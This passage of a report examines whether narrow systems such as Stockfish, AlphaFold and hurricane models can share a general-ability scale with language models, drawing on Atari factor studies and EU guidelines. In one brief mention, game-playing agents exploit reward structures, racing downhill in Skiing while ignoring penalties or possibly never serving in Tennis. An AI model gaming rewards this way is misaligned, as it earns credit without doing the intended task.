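|---|---|---|
| 4 tests in one domain | 0.41 | 1.52 |
| 12 tests in two domains | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| 12 tests in six domains | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 24 tests in six domains | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 12 tests in twelve domains | 0.18 | 0.46 |

For the specialist, doubling the number of tests in the same six domains barely helps, while spreading 12 tests over more domains helps a lot. A reasonable minimum is two tests in each of six domains, only one of which is the speciality. The second test in a domain helps show whether a low score reflects the domain or just that test. The evaluator should choose the tests before seeing any results, run them independently of the developer and publish all the scores. The tests should not be so hard or so easy that most scores are near 0% or 100%.

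About 20 generalists from different developers should take all 12 tests under the same conditions as the specialist. With the deviations assumed above, the estimate of each benchmark's difficulty would then have a standard error of about 0.14. The generalists should also differ widely in capability, or the slopes will be uncertain.

The evaluator can then recalculate the specialist's average position, leaving out each domain in turn. If the mathematics specialist is at +2 in mathematics and −1 in the other five domains, its average is −0.5, which falls to −1 when mathematics is left out. For the generalists assumed here, leaving out one domain typically moves the average by about 0.1.

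A related check is to predict the scores in each domain from the scores in the other five. A position of −1 predicts 27% on the mathematics test, but the specialist scores 88%, an error of 61 percentage points. The typical error in the Rosetta Stone data was about ten points. The evaluator should also repeat some tests with different software and answer formats.

If the specialist's position passes these checks, the evaluator can report it with its standard error and use it to compare the specialist with the generalists. If it fails, the specialist has no single level for an average to estimate, so its six separate domain positions on the generalists' scale are more informative than their average.

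## Can a chess engine or a protein-folding model have a score on the factor?

To place a specialist on the same scale as generalists, we need at least one test they share, and some of the best-known specialists can't take any language test. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, takes a chess position and returns a move. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that hurricane forecasts from the company's WeatherNext family of weather models can give an extra day of warning. The newest WeatherNext model uses recent satellite data and produces hourly forecasts on a grid, according to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*.

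Each narrow system has its own measure of success. For hurricane models, one measure is track error, the distance in nautical miles between a storm's predicted and actual positions. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model was beating even the official US track forecasts that season. Track error doesn't measure reading comprehension, and it is unclear what to enter for this model in a table of language benchmarks.

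### Failed, missing and impossible tests

A language model fails a history question if it answers wrongly. If nobody has asked it the question, its score is missing, but a test would reveal it. Stockfish has no history score because none of the inputs it accepts can represent the question. According to the project's announcement of version 19, an invalid position or command now makes the engine print a critical error and shut down. Its output is just as limited. It cannot comment on its own moves, according to the Stockfish wiki. It cannot even be tested on most chess variants, since Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the official engine supports only standard chess and Chess960, which shuffles the starting position.

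AlphaFold is a less obvious case because its input is a string of letters. It would read the word CAT as the amino acids cysteine, alanine and threonine, and output a set of coordinates, which can't be marked against the answer key for a reading test.

Statistical methods for filling in missing scores assume that a true score exists. For example, if a parent skips a survey question about the age of their youngest child, an analyst can estimate the answer from similar people, but there is no age to estimate for someone who has no children.

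A crash is harder to classify. For *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems* (2018), Stephenson, Levine and colleagues ran 27 game-playing agents on 108 small video games. Some agents occasionally crashed because the game software had changed since their developers wrote them. The researchers kept only the nearly four million runs that ended in a win or a loss, treating crashes as missing results. This is reasonable when the software is at fault, but it would inflate the score of an agent that crashed mainly in games it was about to lose.

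### One engine, five averages

Suppose a battery has five language benchmarks and one chess test, and the population consists of language models that have taken all six. On chess, Stockfish scores four standard deviations above the average language model, or +4. The models average 50% on each language benchmark, with a standard deviation of 25 points, so a score of 0% is −2. Stockfish's average across the six tests depends on what the analyst enters for the five it can't take.

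| Rule for the five language tests | Value entered for each | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, at 0% | −2 | −1.0 |
| Submit random answers on the engine's behalf | −1 | −0.17 |
| Fill in the population mean | 0 | +0.67 |
| Predict them from chess, assuming a correlation of 0.3 | +1.2 | +1.67 |
| Ignore them | none | +4.0 |

The engine plays the same chess in every row, but its score ranges from well below the average language model's to far above it. The second row assumes four answer options, so guessing yields 25%. Adding a few lines of code that pick a random letter would raise the engine's score by 0.83 without adding any ability. A factor score would use different weights from this plain average, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

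The failure rule also makes the engine's score depend on the progress of other systems. If language models improve until their mean score is 80% with a standard deviation of ten points, a score of 0% standardizes to −8 and the engine's average falls to −6, assuming its chess score stays at +4.

Counting the five language tests as failures is a sensible way to show how many of the six tasks a user could complete with Stockfish alone, which is one. This count measures coverage and can be made without standard deviations, loadings or other models. All five averages are arbitrary as estimates of general ability, and the accurate entry for each language test is "not applicable".

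### Factors among game-playing agents

Stockfish may have no score on the language models' factor, but other kinds of AI system could have general factors of their own. The best evidence comes from agents that play video games. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) used published results on 57 Atari 2600 games for the 62 algorithms that remained after it excluded 54 with scores on fewer than 40 games. It rescaled each score so that 0 meant random play and 100 meant human level, then took logarithms because scores differed by orders of magnitude.

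A few games predicted the rest well. Scores on the best single predictor, *Zaxxon*, explained 90% of the variance in the algorithms' median scores, while scores on *Surround* explained almost none. Five games together explained 98%, and the median estimated from them was typically within about 10% of the true one. The same five games explained 71.5% of the variance in scores on all the individual games, and ten games explained 80%.

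The 71.5% measures something different from the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found for language models. Their figure is the share explained by a single factor, whereas five games can reflect up to five separate dimensions. Aitchison and colleagues did not extract a factor, so their results don't show how much a single factor would explain.

Some games didn't fit the common pattern. *Skiing* correlated at about −0.5 with four other games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*. *Skiing* awards all its points at the end, and algorithms easily learn to race downhill while ignoring the penalties. Scores on the five games also poorly predicted scores on games in which an agent must explore for a long time before finding any reward.

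Later work supports using small subsets. *ARLBench* (2024) found that its subsets correlated at 0.92 to 0.95 with the full sets of environments. It needed a separate subset for each learning algorithm, because some environments require a choice among fixed actions, others require continuous movement, and not every algorithm can handle both. Even game-playing agents therefore cannot all take the same tests. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) still used the five Atari games, but added seven others to cover more kinds of problem.

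Results on individual games also suggest a common dimension. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found that stronger techniques were more likely to succeed on 37 of 41 Atari games and 148 of 154 games from a separate competition. *Tennis* was an exception, possibly because an agent can avoid losing points by never serving.

The strength of such a dimension depends on how success is measured. When Stephenson and colleagues compared agents by points, most games correlated positively, although three clusters of games with late rewards correlated negatively with everything else. When they used win rates for the same agents and games, most correlations were weak. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) found two significant dimensions in agents' performance across games. The first largely separated agents that simulate at least ten steps of play from those that simulate three or none.

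### Two factors with the same name

A dominant factor among Atari algorithms and one among language models could both reasonably be called "general" and still be unrelated, because each summarises what makes the members of its own population differ.

For Atari, those members are mostly learning methods. *Game-TARS* (2025) recounts that early work on these games used one learning algorithm but trained it separately on each game. An algorithm's 57 scores can therefore come from 57 networks, each of which plays one game. A high score on an Atari factor would show that a method can learn many games, but every resulting network could still be narrow. Aitchison and colleagues also note that leading algorithms used over a thousand times as many frames of play in 2020 as in 2015, so training time may produce part of the common dimension, as model size does among language models.

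An analyst would need systems with scores on both batteries to find out whether the two factors are related, because without them the results share no scale. Even two sets of game-playing agents can be too different to combine. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analysed their two sets separately because the Atari agents saw only the screen, while the competition agents received a description of the game's state and a simulator for trying out moves.

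People can be tested with both ordinary tasks and games. *Measuring Cognitive Abilities in the Wild* (2020) estimated the same cognitive abilities from each. The main factor explained 46% of the variance for the tasks and 72% for the games, with very similar loadings. But the researchers had designed the game measures to predict the task measures, so some of the similarity was built in.

### Agents that could connect the populations

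The closest AI counterpart to those people is an agent trained on text, images and control tasks. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was an early example. It converted all its data into one sequence of tokens and used a single set of weights to chat, caption images, play Atari games and move a robot arm. Gato is one system that can take both a language test and an Atari test, unlike a learning method with 57 networks.

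Its successors fill various parts of the gap. SIMA follows written instructions in three-dimensional games, taking the screen as input and acting through a keyboard and mouse. *Game-TARS* points out, however, that SIMA's early versions were tested mainly on short tasks in a limited set of games. *OmniActor* (2025) describes newer agents such as GEA, which handles robots, games, navigation and computer interfaces.

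Such agents also allow direct comparisons with specialists. *D2E* (2025) compared one model trained on many games with models trained on one game each. The task was to work out a player's keyboard and mouse actions from the screen. The generalist did better across the six games used in training, beating the specialist by 57.6 percentage points in keyboard accuracy on one of them. On a new shooting game, it reached 63%, at least matching the specialist. This puts generalists and specialists on one scale for that task, but the scale doesn't cover language.

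A handful of multi-domain agents would be too few to establish how the Atari and language factors are related. If ten independent agents took both batteries and their two factor scores correlated at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.92. The correlation could also be different for systems trained for only one of the domains.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared language models' ranks on games with their ranks on 20 ordinary benchmarks, from factual knowledge to puzzles. The models' ranks on *Super Mario Bros.* were less stable and agreed less well with the ordinary benchmarks, probably because results varied from run to run or because the game depends heavily on vision.

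Stockfish and language models can be compared on chess, since language models can play by writing moves. But chess would be the only test they share, so Stockfish's position on the common scale would depend entirely on it. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory in different units. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18, and 44 points equal 44 × ln(10)/400, or about 0.25 logits. If the chess test had a slope of 1, the upgrade would raise Stockfish's "general" capability by up to 0.25 units, even though it had only improved at chess.

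### A language model with a specialist attached

A specialist can also be used in language tests through a language model that calls it when needed. Commercial products already work this way. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced that the weather model is now part of the Gemini chatbot, Search and Maps.

If a language model scores +1 on each of the five language benchmarks and 0 on chess, its average is 0.83. Connecting it to Stockfish leaves the language scores unchanged and raises the chess score to +4, which brings the average to 1.5. That average describes the combined system, since Stockfish alone still can't answer a history question and the language model alone still plays average chess.

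The gain of 0.67 can't be credited to the engine alone either, because it also depends on how well the language model uses the engine. If the model copies the position incorrectly in half of the games, the engine will analyse the wrong position or crash in those games. A crash counts as a failed test here, since the combined system was able to receive the question. Evaluators should therefore test the language model with and without the engine, and pair the same engine with several language models to see how much the gain varies.

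Tools can also change the factor itself. If every language model called Stockfish, their chess scores would hardly vary, so chess could no longer contribute to a general factor, however well the models played. Krakauer links a change in the direction of the general factor among recent models to their outsourcing of reasoning to tools. The data can't be used to test this explanation because they contain only one score per model on each benchmark, rather than separate scores with and without tools.

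### Is a common scale worth having?

One view is that Stockfish, AlphaFold and the hurricane model are narrow by construction, so classifying them doesn't require a factor score. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI come close to this view. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a model counts as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Chess moves, protein structures and storm tracks are not among these outputs, so the three systems would not qualify however much computation their training used. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a task whose models are likely to fall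 outside the rules.

An inspector can check a system's inputs and outputs without choosing a rule for missing scores or a population to compare it with. If the system can't process language, it is narrow with respect to language tasks, but a system that can process language may still be narrow. The guidelines allow for this by excluding models that meet both conditions but perform only a narrow range of tasks. Inputs and outputs alone aren't enough to identify those models.

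Supporters of a common scale can also reply that "narrow" doesn't describe how capable a specialist is or whether it is becoming broader. Within one domain, a scale based on task difficulty is feasible. The measure could be the number of moves a chess player must look ahead, or the number of days before a hurricane reaches land. Across domains, someone would still have to decide how many moves equal one day, and neither Stockfish nor the hurricane model can take the other's test to help with that decision.

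For systems like these, describing depth and breadth separately is more useful than giving a shared number. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Krakauer mentions, defines depth as performance on particular tasks and breadth as the range of tasks. Stockfish has great depth in chess and almost no breadth, whatever one concludes about the language models' factor. A legal exemption based on that narrowness should apply only to the engine with its present inputs and outputs. If a developer connects it to a language model, the combined system can take the language tests and needs its own assessment.
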